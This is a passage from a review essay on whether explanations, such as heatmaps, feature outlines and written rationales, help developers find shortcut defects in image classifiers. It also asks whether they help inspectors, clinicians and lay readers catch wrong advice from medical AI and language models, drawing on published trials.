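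The shoulder shortcut matters because it carried over from one dataset to the other. If sicker patients are in a similar position everywhere, a model that uses position will do fairly well in a new hospital without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues therefore warn that good results on outside data do not prove that a model is sound. This is the best argument for explanations in their study, because testing on outside data can miss such a defect.

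Some of the groups that built the original detectors had also used heatmaps. DeGrave notes that each group reported only one to three, usually without a medical expert to interpret them.

### Asking dermatologists what changed

Heatmaps can show which parts of an image affect a model's output but not which features of those parts matter, and they are of little use when the relevant feature is spread over the whole image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) instead used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, two of them from smartphone apps, that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. For each classifier, they trained a generative model to make two versions of a photograph that were as similar as possible, one classified as benign and the other as malignant.

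Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these images in random order, without knowing which version was which. They said which version looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. The most common difference was darker pigment in the mole, which doctors also consider when assessing moles. But the versions also differed in the surrounding skin, for instance in its hair, texture or pinkness.

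Pinkness is easy to change without a generative model, so the researchers shifted the colours of all 20,260 images in one dataset and ran the classifiers again. One classifier rated the pinker images as more benign and another rated them as more malignant, as the dermatologists' notes had suggested. A phone's camera settings could therefore affect a diagnosis. The generated versions that were rated as more malignant also tended to have darker surrounding skin. The classifiers may be responding to skin tone or only to lighting, and the method cannot separate the two because the generative model may change both together.

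Here too, a conventional test had already shown that none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on an independent set of images. The audit added possible reasons that heatmaps would probably have missed. However, it could find only features that a dermatologist can see and describe, and DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier may use others.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

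In most of these cases, the people reading the explanations were experts in finding shortcuts or had good reason to expect one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a developer does not suspect a shortcut. They planted three shortcuts, a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background, in the training data for models that judged bone age, knee arthritis and dog breeds.

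They first tested whether each model used the shortcut. They took images that the model had not assigned to the shortcut's class, added the shortcut, and counted how many the model then assigned to that class. They called the model defective if more than 85% switched and sound if fewer than 10% did. They could then judge the explanations against a known right answer, which the real cases lack.

When the researchers gave a defective model an image with the tag, heatmaps highlighted the tag, but they were much less reliable for the blur. They also often highlighted the tag for a sound model that ignored it. A developer therefore can't conclude from a heatmap alone that a model depends on the tag, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues also had to test their model by cutting the tag out of horse photos and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari.

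Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps gave no reliable sign of a defect on images without the shortcut, which may be the only images a developer has if the shortcut is rare. Their results are a little less clear than that, because with three of the four heatmap methods, the maps from sound and defective models were only weakly similar. But a developer normally has just one model and cannot make this comparison, and an unusual map would not show that the model relies on a hospital tag.

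They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants were warned about possible shortcuts and others were not. The explanations were heatmaps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

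| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Defective model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the group with concept scores rejected the defective model, and only when warned. Someone has to name the concept in advance, so this method can only check for a defect that someone already suspects.

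The result is slightly less bleak than the paper's title suggests. Without a warning, people with heatmaps or concept scores rated the defective model a point lower than the sound one, while people with no explanation rated both the same. The explanations seem to have made people hesitate. But their rating of 3 for the defective model is the middle of the scale, and a hesitant developer may still release the model.

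In reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts, and tests this by comparing explanations from models with and without a shortcut. This would mean that the explanations contain useful information, but not that a person with only the defective model would notice it.

### Defects that spread from one model to many

Developers now often start from a foundation model that someone else has trained on a huge collection of images without task-specific labels. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports shortcuts in such models too. A single defect in a foundation model can affect every system that developers build on it.

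Researchers built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a foundation model for medical images, using images from a large hospital collection and a smaller, more varied one. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on people with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It made no mistakes on the hospital images, but in the smaller collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the people without COVID-19. The researchers then used a method that explains why a model treats two images as similar, and found that the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 images came from text printed on both.

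A developer who knew where each image came from could have found the 40% by calculating accuracy separately for each source. The explanation required neither the image sources nor a finished COVID-19 detector, so the makers of the foundation model could have produced it before anyone built on their work. CLIP, a general-purpose model, had a similar weakness involving text in images. When the researchers added a logo to every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

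In their factory example, a simple system flags a product as defective if its photograph differs too much from photographs of good products. Heatmaps showed that the system relied mostly on the defects but also on irrelevant background pixels, and further analysis traced this to very fine detail in the images. The researchers replaced the software that shrinks the photographs with a better version that smooths out such detail, and the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%. A factory could make the same change as a routine upgrade, and the original test data would not reveal the danger.

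### Repairing the model and checking the repair

An additive model is the easiest to repair because an expert can edit one term without changing the others. Removing an input and retraining is less certain to fix the defect. Caruana and colleagues note that when inputs are correlated, removing one changes the remaining terms, so a model retrained without asthma could recover part of the same pattern from wheezing or chronic lung disease.

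Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether retraining a model to fix a defect improved its accuracy on data from another source. The model sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and it relied heavily on headers and authors' names. It was right about 94.0% of test posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. When it was retrained without many of the misleading words, its accuracy fell to 88.6% on the test posts but rose to 69.0% on the websites. A developer who relied on the test score would therefore have picked the worse model.

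They then asked online workers with no knowledge of machine learning to improve the worse one. Each worker saw explanations of ten predictions and marked words that had nothing to do with religion, and the researchers retrained the model without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the models did much better on the websites, which the workers had never seen. The models improved more when a program chose varied examples for the workers than when it chose examples at random. The experiment didn't include workers who only pruned a list of the model's vocabulary, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on explanations of individual predictions.

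Better data is the more promising way to repair an X-ray model. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that new model designs had made little difference, whereas changing the data had "a very sizable impact". He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that extra data do not necessarily remove a shortcut, and offers software to check a collection before training.

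Developers can also test the data for a particular shortcut. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that detect only one property, such as sharpness. If such a model can tell the positive images from the negative ones, the dataset has that shortcut. The tests found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Like concept scores, the tests work only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

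When retraining is impractical, a developer can try to edit the model directly. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, aiming to protect every system built on CLIP at once.

The original test data are a poor way to check any repair, because the defect improves the model's score on them. Outside data are better, but they would not have shown whether a repair to the pneumonia model had worked, since other hospitals presumably also rush asthmatic patients to intensive care. For a shortcut in an image, the developer can repeat the test that Adebayo and colleagues used on the shortcuts they had planted. If pasting a tag onto 100 X-rays that the model calls healthy changes 90 of the answers before the repair and 5 after it, the model no longer depends much on that tag, though it may still depend on something else.

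### What the successful searches had in common

The successful searches covered a lot of the model's behaviour. Caruana and colleagues could inspect all 56 terms in their model. A heatmap covers only one image, so it can show a shortcut only if that image contains it. With a tag on a fifth of the horse pictures, a developer who looks at heatmaps of three random horse pictures has a 49% chance of seeing at least one tag (1 − 0.8³), and ten heatmaps raise the chance to 89%. If only 1% of the pictures had the tag, ten heatmaps would give a chance of about 10%. SpRAy addresses this by sorting thousands of heatmaps by computer.

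Someone also had to recognise the fault. Anyone can see that a model shouldn't use a source tag to identify a horse, but it took doctors to explain why asthma seemed to protect people. Reliance on a blurred background is harder to recognise, because a heatmap that highlights the background looks much the same whether the model is using its content or its sharpness.

The researchers with the most convincing results treated the explanation as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the input. Heatmaps often highlight a tag that the model does not use, so a developer who skips this test may spend weeks repairing a defect that does not exist.

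Finding a defect protects people only if someone can act on it. The pneumonia team could choose another model before any patient depended on the defective one. The dermatology researchers, by contrast, were outsiders examining apps that people could already download and whose developers had not published how they trained them.

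## Catching wrong AI advice in inspection and medical diagnosis

An inspector or doctor using a model at work has to decide about a single circuit board or patient, often within seconds. They can only accept the model's advice or overrule it, whereas a developer who finds a shortcut can repair or abandon the model.

### Heatmaps for circuit-board inspectors

The best-controlled evidence that an explanation can help people catch wrong advice comes from a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, by Julian Senoner and colleagues, reports a preregistered trial with 48 workers from one shift. Each worker had 35 minutes to judge the same 200 photographs of circuit boards, or about ten seconds per board. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing or wrong component.

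Every worker saw a reference picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. They knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes. A random selection of the workers also saw a heatmap that marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. Since the scores were identical in both groups, this comparison isolates the explanation. (Nobody worked without the AI, so the trial cannot say what the score itself was worth.)

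Because most boards were faultless, the researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faultless boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. A worker who approved all 200 boards would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Workers with the score alone averaged 88.6%, and workers with the heatmap averaged 96.3%. The AI alone achieved 95.6%, and 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps did better. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

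Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers without them. This is good evidence that an explanation can help people catch mistakes, but the AI made very few, and the result might have been different with other boards. The AI missed 2 of the 28 defects, and its balanced accuracy implies that it also wrongly flagged three faultless boards, making five errors in all. The published percentages fit groups of 26 and 22 workers, which would mean that the workers with heatmaps accepted 4 of 130 wrong predictions and those without accepted 15 of 110.

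Most of the improvement came from boards on which the AI was right. By the reported rates, a worker with only the score made about 13 mistakes in 200 boards, and a worker with a heatmap made about 3. Only about half a mistake of that difference involved wrong advice. The rest were cases in which workers without a heatmap overruled correct advice. Workers with heatmaps found 26 defects on average, against 23 for the others, and the AI had already flagged most of the additional ones. Without a heatmap to show them where to look, some workers probably saw a low score, could not find the fault and approved the board anyway.

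Heatmaps also helped people without long experience. When the researchers repeated the task with online workers from outside the industry, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 in the factory.

### Radiologists accepted more advice, right or wrong

Senoner and colleagues ran a second preregistered trial, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions (patches of abnormal tissue, some of them cancerous) in 50 chest X-rays. Seven of the X-rays had a lesion. The AI was weaker than the one in the first trial. It found five of the seven, and its balanced accuracy of 82.2% implies that it raised three false alarms.

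| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Sum of the last two rows | 179.9% | 195.5% | 130.1% | 132.9% |

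The last row roughly measures how well people told good advice from bad, with 100% meaning they couldn't tell them apart. It rose by almost 16 points for the factory workers but by less than 3 for the radiologists. The heatmaps made the radiologists more willing to agree with the AI, almost regardless of whether it was right. The share of wrong advice they overruled fell from 57.7% to 50.8%, which could be chance, since the figures again come from five images. But there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch errors.

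Their accuracy improved because agreeing with the AI more often removed some of their false alarms. They were very cautious, finding more lesions than the AI but also reporting lesions in about 14 of 43 healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 10 of 43 with them. The AI raised only three false alarms. Fewer false alarms might spare patients an unnecessary CT scan, but this benefit doesn't come from catching the AI's mistakes.

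The most likely reason for the contrast is that factory workers can check a highlighted spot more easily than radiologists can. A factory worker can compare the spot with the reference picture and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who finds a shadow still has to judge whether it is a lesion, without a picture of the same patient's healthy lungs for comparison.

### Naming the features of a mole

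*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for features dermatologists use, such as black dots near the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two. Its explanation goes beyond a heatmap by listing the features and outlining each one on the photograph.

The researchers tested the system with 116 clinicians in three successive phases. Their balanced accuracy averaged 66.2% without AI, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the diagnosis and an explanation. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system's by 18%. With explanations, the clinicians also agreed with 67.9% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, up from 63.0% without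 them, though this increase could be due to chance.

A follow-up had a better result. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, gave 76 dermatologists 16 images each and tracked their eye movements. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013), a gain of slightly less than half an image per person. It might have helped that the model was more accurate than before, that the system showed only the explanation it was most confident about, and that the dermatologists no longer had to rate their trust and confidence.

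However, every dermatologist saw the images first with the diagnosis alone and then again with the explanation, so a second look at the same moles might have improved their answers even without the explanation. The researchers cite radiology studies to argue that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before. That makes memory a less likely cause, but it doesn't rule out practice or a change in how carefully people worked. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have largely settled the question.

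*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% once a heatmap was added. The last gain was not significant, even though the order of the phases should favour explanations. The review rated only eight of its studies, about one in six, as having a low risk of bias.

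### A model built to mislead

The AI's errors in these trials were not planned. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately built some models to make systematic errors. They gave 457 US clinicians descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The clinicians judged two cases without AI, three with advice from an ordinary model and three with advice from a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps with the advice.

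Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| | Advice only | Advice and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. That is about as clear a warning as a heatmap can give. Biased advice lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by about 11 points, and the heatmaps restored only about 2 of them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heatmaps may have protected clinicians somewhat, but they are very unlikely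 to have protected them fully.

Jabbour commented that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician in the study also saw only three cases from a biased model, alongside three from a model that worked properly, whereas a developer can compare hundreds of heatmaps and see that they repeatedly highlight the bones.

The ordinary model's heatmaps added 1.5 points, far less than in the trials by Senoner and colleagues. Senoner and colleagues suggest that also seeing biased explanations may have lowered people's trust. If so, the heatmaps made clinicians slightly more wary of the ordinary model without protecting them from the biased one.

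### Step-by-step reasons from a language model

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, a model now well out of date, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

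The plain diagnosis raised accuracy by 5.0 points over working alone and the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. The step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points, 7.2 points more than the plain diagnosis did (p = 0.040).

But GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when asked for its reasoning (16 of 20) than when it gave a plain diagnosis (15 of 20), so the radiologists who saw reasoning had slightly better advice. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, but this also removed the cases in which the form of the advice mattered most.

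When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time with the reasoning and 30.6% with the plain answer. These figures do not support the researchers' claim that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The gain therefore probably came from cases in which the AI was right, as it did for the radiologists who looked for lung lesions. A cleaner trial would keep the diagnosis for each case the same and vary only the reasoning shown with it.

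Some trials cannot show whether explanations help people catch wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases in which the advice was correct.

### Warnings of low blood oxygen

Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, also worked with anaesthesiologists on Prescience, a system that predicts hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) during surgery. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery*, trained and tested it on records of about 53,000 procedures. It estimates the risk over the next five minutes and divides it into factors. In one of their examples,

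0.75 (normal pulse) × 1.4 (low tidal volume) × 1.9 (high body mass index) × 1.2 (other factors) = 2.4,

so the patient's odds of hypoxemia are 2.4 times the usual odds.

Five anaesthesiologists watched replays of recorded data and estimated the risk, in some cases with help from Prescience and in others without. These are the resulting AUCs:

| | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
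|---|---|---|---|
| Before surgery | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| During surgery | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The improvement is large, but the doctors always saw the risk and its explanation together, so the explanation may have contributed much of the gain or none of it. The doctors also did worse than Prescience alone, and Lundberg and colleagues conclude that doctors who moved away from its estimate were more likely to be wrong than right. The University of Washington (2018) adds that the researchers chose hard cases for the real-time test, such as patients whose oxygen level was stable for ten minutes and then dropped.

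This explanation may be most useful for suggesting what to change, but the test left that out because the doctors were watching recordings and could not act on it. Knowing that tidal volume, the amount of gas the patient exhales with each breath, is too low may do little for a doctor's estimate of the risk, but an anaesthesiologist can often increase it. About 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings that the anaesthesiologist controls.

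A trial during real operations could measure whether the explanations lead to better treatment, but Prescience was not ready for operating rooms in 2018. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) reviewed research published up to March 2026 and found that machine-learning models in anesthesiology were still largely unused at the bedside.

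### Can the reader verify the answer?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2022) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. Its main example is an AI's answer that a maze has a way through. A person given only that answer has to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI also draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall.

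Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, but a model can reach a wrong answer for a sensible reason. Fok and Weld therefore consider an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning fairly unimportant for a single decision. An explanation that proves the answer correct is useful even if the model found it another way.

They count explanations as successful only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. In their table of 29 experiments, explanations achieved this in only five, all with answers that people could check, such as mazes and factual questions. In three more, the pair did better than either alone, but it did so without explanations too.

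The factory trial mostly fits this account. Workers could check a highlighted spot against the reference picture, and with heatmaps they beat the AI. It is harder to explain how they caught defects that the AI missed. Fok and Weld note that verification can be one-sided, since a bad path through a maze does not prove that there is no good one. Similarly, a worker can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the highlighted spot, but an unmarked board may still have a defect, so heatmaps should be of little use for defects that the AI missed. Yet the 26 workers with heatmaps seem to have accepted only four wrong predictions in total, so they would have caught the two missed defects in at least 48 of 52 cases. Perhaps the heatmaps marked these defects although the score stayed above 90, or perhaps the defects were easy to see.

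The chest X-ray trial is awkward for the account in another way, because radiologists with heatmaps also beat the AI on balanced accuracy, by 83.8% to 82.2%, although they had become no better at spotting its mistakes. But their ordinary accuracy, the share of X-rays they got right, was only about 79%, against 90% for the AI. Whether this trial meets Fok and Weld's standard depends on how much worse it is to miss a lesion than to raise a false alarm.

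The melanoma explanations name and outline each feature, but dermatologists can't use them to verify a diagnosis when they disagree about which features a mole has. Clinicians in the 2024 study often disagreed about this. The features that two clinicians chose for the same image had an average overlap of 0.28, where 1 would mean identical choices.

Nobody can verify Prescience's predictions in advance, because the hypoxemia has not happened yet. Fok and Weld object to judging reliance by outcomes in such cases. If a lender follows the same advice about two identical loan applicants, and one repays while the other defaults, it makes little sense to say that the lender was right to follow it for one and wrong for the other. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely to be right than the person. By that standard, the anaesthesiologists should have changed Prescience's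 estimates less often.

An explanation can also help by exposing a serious flaw in the model's reasoning. Fok and Weld give the example of a lung-cancer model that highlights something outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians similar explanations, with little effect. Fok and Weld expect such explanations to fail often, because a model can be right for the wrong reason, and someone who rejects its reasoning still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

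### Is checking worth the effort?

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose maze experiment is one of the five successes in Fok and Weld's table, argue that people use an explanation to check the AI when checking takes less effort than doing the task themselves. On this account, an explanation can be useful without proving anything, if it saves enough work. Fok and Weld largely agree, and suggest that a path drawn nine-tenths of the way through the maze might still be enough.

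This works well for the factory because a worker may not have time to inspect every component on a board in the ten seconds allowed, but can easily look at one spot. The workers received no bonus for accuracy, so they might not have used an explanation that took much extra effort.

Effort does not explain why the radiologists did not also catch more errors. Looking at a highlighted spot is quick on an X-ray too, and they spent about ten seconds per image with or without heatmaps. The difference is how much they could learn from looking, as Fok and Weld argue. The biased models are also a problem for the effort account if effort means only reading the explanation, because a highlighted bone is quick to notice. The account would fit better if effort included the harder work of then diagnosing the patient without the AI.

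The eye-tracking study fits least well with the idea that explanations help by saving effort. When dermatologists agreed with the AI, their eyes rested on an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The explanations apparently gave them more to look at, and their accuracy still rose slightly. If seeing the images a second time did not cause the rise, they may have benefited from examining them for longer.

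The effort account better predicts whether people will check AI advice, while the verification account better predicts whether checking will help them tell if the advice is right. The factory heatmaps were quick to use and helped people judge the advice. The chest X-ray heatmaps were just as quick to use but could not show whether the advice was right.

### Making people think before they see the advice

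If people accept AI advice because checking it is too much work, a designer can make them do some of that work, an approach researchers call cognitive forcing. The system may ask for the person's own answer before it shows the AI's, which prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Fok and Weld also describe a design that presents evidence for and against several options without recommending one.

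They warn that such designs can improve accuracy at the expense of speed, effort and satisfaction. In the factory trial, checking 200 boards at five seconds each takes about 17 minutes. If workers had to commit to an answer before seeing the score, and this doubled their time, they would need 33 of the 35 minutes allowed. The factory could instead require a second judgement only for the 29 boards that the AI flagged. This would add less than three minutes, but it would not help workers catch the two defects that the AI missed.

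Showing people alternatives does not necessarily make them think harder. Doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, and GPT-4 gave radiologists similar lists, ranked. When the top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave it as their own answer 63% or 80% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was correct. With a single plain diagnosis, the figures were 25% and 31%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 was wrong about different cases in the two groups. Still, the lists, which were more than three times as long as the plain answers, seem to have made radiologists less independent, perhaps because putting one diagnosis first amounted to recommending it.

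Another option is to change how the AI phrases its advice, which need not add reading time. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased AI recommended an action, both groups called the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the AI only flagged information about the case and left the choice to them, their decisions remained unbiased. However, people may also disregard a flag when the AI is right.

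## Checking the answers of language models

A language model can write a fluent argument for any answer, right or wrong, whereas a heatmap can only point to part of an image. To prepare the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. Both times it wrote a paragraph of reasons, much like the ones it wrote when they asked only the question.

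The researchers had chosen the answers, so the reasons could not describe how the model had reached them. In ordinary use the reasons might describe this, but the reader cannot tell without inspecting the model's internal workings. As Fok and Weld argue, it matters more for a single answer whether the reasons let the reader verify it.

### One false claim and four aids

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims that other people had written to fool them. One was that Joe Torre managed the New York Yankees to four World Series titles and ranks third in Major League Baseball history with 2,326 wins as a manager. All of this is true except the rank, which is fifth.

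A written rationale is a paragraph of reasons for an answer. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to support the claim that Torre ranked third, it wrote that evidence from Wikipedia confirmed the claim, added that he had managed the Yankees from 1996 to 2007, and repeated the rank. A baseball fan who recognises the dates may well trust the rank too. The rationale mentions Wikipedia, but the reader has only the model's account of what Wikipedia contains.

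A link to the source removes that dependence, because anyone can look up Torre's rank in his Wikipedia article and find that it is fifth. The rationale can persuade readers, but it doesn't let them check the answer.

Arguments for and against the claim are less decisive. GPT-3.5's argument against it correctly ranked Torre fifth and also cited Wikipedia. A reader with both arguments knows that they differ on Torre's rank, but has to open the article to find out which is right.

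The fourth aid is a critique, in which a second model looks for mistakes in the first one's answer. In this example, a good critique would identify the wrong rank, much like the case against. But the second model can also report that it found no mistakes, whereas a model told to argue against a claim has to produce an argument even if the claim is true.

### Rationales for right and wrong answers

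Si and colleagues divided 80 people into five groups of 16, and each person judged 20 claims, half of them true. People who saw only the claim were right 59% of the time. Those who also saw GPT-3.5's verdict and rationale were right 74% of the time, and those who also saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages were right 73% of the time. People took 1.0 minute per claim with the rationale and 2.5 minutes with the passages.

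The averages hide a large difference between the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly (78% of them) and the rest:

| What people saw | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was right | Accuracy where GPT-3.5 was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Verdict and rationale | 87% | 35% |
| Verdict, rationale and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

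People shown a wrong rationale did worse than chance. However, nobody saw the verdict without the rationale, so the verdict alone might have misled them just as often.

Kim and colleagues included that comparison. They gave 308 people eight questions each, all with two possible answers, and an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta that was right half the time. Some answers came with a rationale, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. These are the shares of right answers that people accepted and wrong answers that they rejected:

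| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 89.0% |
| Answer and rationale | 78.2% | 17.2% | 95.4% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% | 105.2% |
| Answer, rationale and links | 79.9% | 23.1% | 103.0% |

The first sum is below 100% because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. Adding a rationale made people accept more answers of both kinds, with a larger increase for right answers. The rationale therefore had some value, but it did not help people catch mistakes. People rated how well Theta had justified its answer at an average of 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong.

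In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), 136 people judged an AI's answers to questions about short texts. Their performance did not differ significantly between types of explanation, or between having an explanation and having none. People who trusted the AI more did worse, as one would expect when half of its answers were wrong.

People may catch more of a model's mistakes when it gives its estimated chance of being right than when it explains its answer. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 37.5% of a model's mistakes with the estimate and 16.2% with an explanation. But in the August 2026 revision of their paper, the differences between the four kinds of support they tested were not significant (p = 0.055).

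### Links that few people open

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, links were the only addition that helped people with both right and wrong answers. With links but no rationale, people rejected 31.8% of wrong answers, ten percentage points more than with the answer alone. Adding a rationale to the links removed most of that gain. The rationale may have satisfied people before they looked further, although it reduced clicking only slightly, from 28.2% to 25.0% for right answers and from 27.9% to 22.1% for wrong ones.

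Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more. Even 37.0% is low, given that the links were real and mostly led to accurate information. A fake or irrelevant link could make a wrong answer look better supported than it is.

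Whether to show the rationale as well as the links depends on how often the model is right. If the rates in the table hold, people do better with links alone only when the model is right less than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with links alone. Current models are far more accurate than the ones in these experiments, so a product team that measures only people's average accuracy will probably keep the rationale, even though people then miss more of the model's mistakes.

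Si and colleagues put the Wikipedia passages on the screen, so nobody had to click. When the model's rationale was wrong, adding the passages raised people's accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the groups were so small that this could be chance, and people lost the time that the rationale had saved them. For 18.5% of the claims, the passages lacked some of the evidence needed. On those claims, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people did worse too. The source a model relies on can therefore lack evidence that readers need on the same questions the model gets wrong.

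### Rationales that contradict themselves

One of Kim and colleagues' questions was whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The wrong response was "yes", but its rationale listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. By those figures, Brazil has roughly half the population, so a reader can tell that the answer is wrong without opening a link.

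Three of the 12 rationales for wrong answers contradicted themselves in this way, disproving the answers they were meant to support. People still accepted 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% when the rationale for a wrong answer was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the acceptance rate may have been lower because those three questions were easier.

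Si and colleagues found that people used the same cue. When people who saw only the model's explanation correctly rejected its verdict, the most common reason they gave (40.7%) was that the explanation contradicted itself. This safeguard is fragile because a better model's wrong answers may be more consistent. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight contradictions.

### Arguments for and against

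Replacing GPT-3.5's single rationale with arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the rationale was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when the rationale was right. Overall, the two-sided arguments were no better than the Wikipedia passages. People mostly chose the side that seemed more convincing, which works badly if the model can invent a convincing fact for the false side. They did better when GPT-3.5 failed to argue as instructed and supported the same answer in both arguments.

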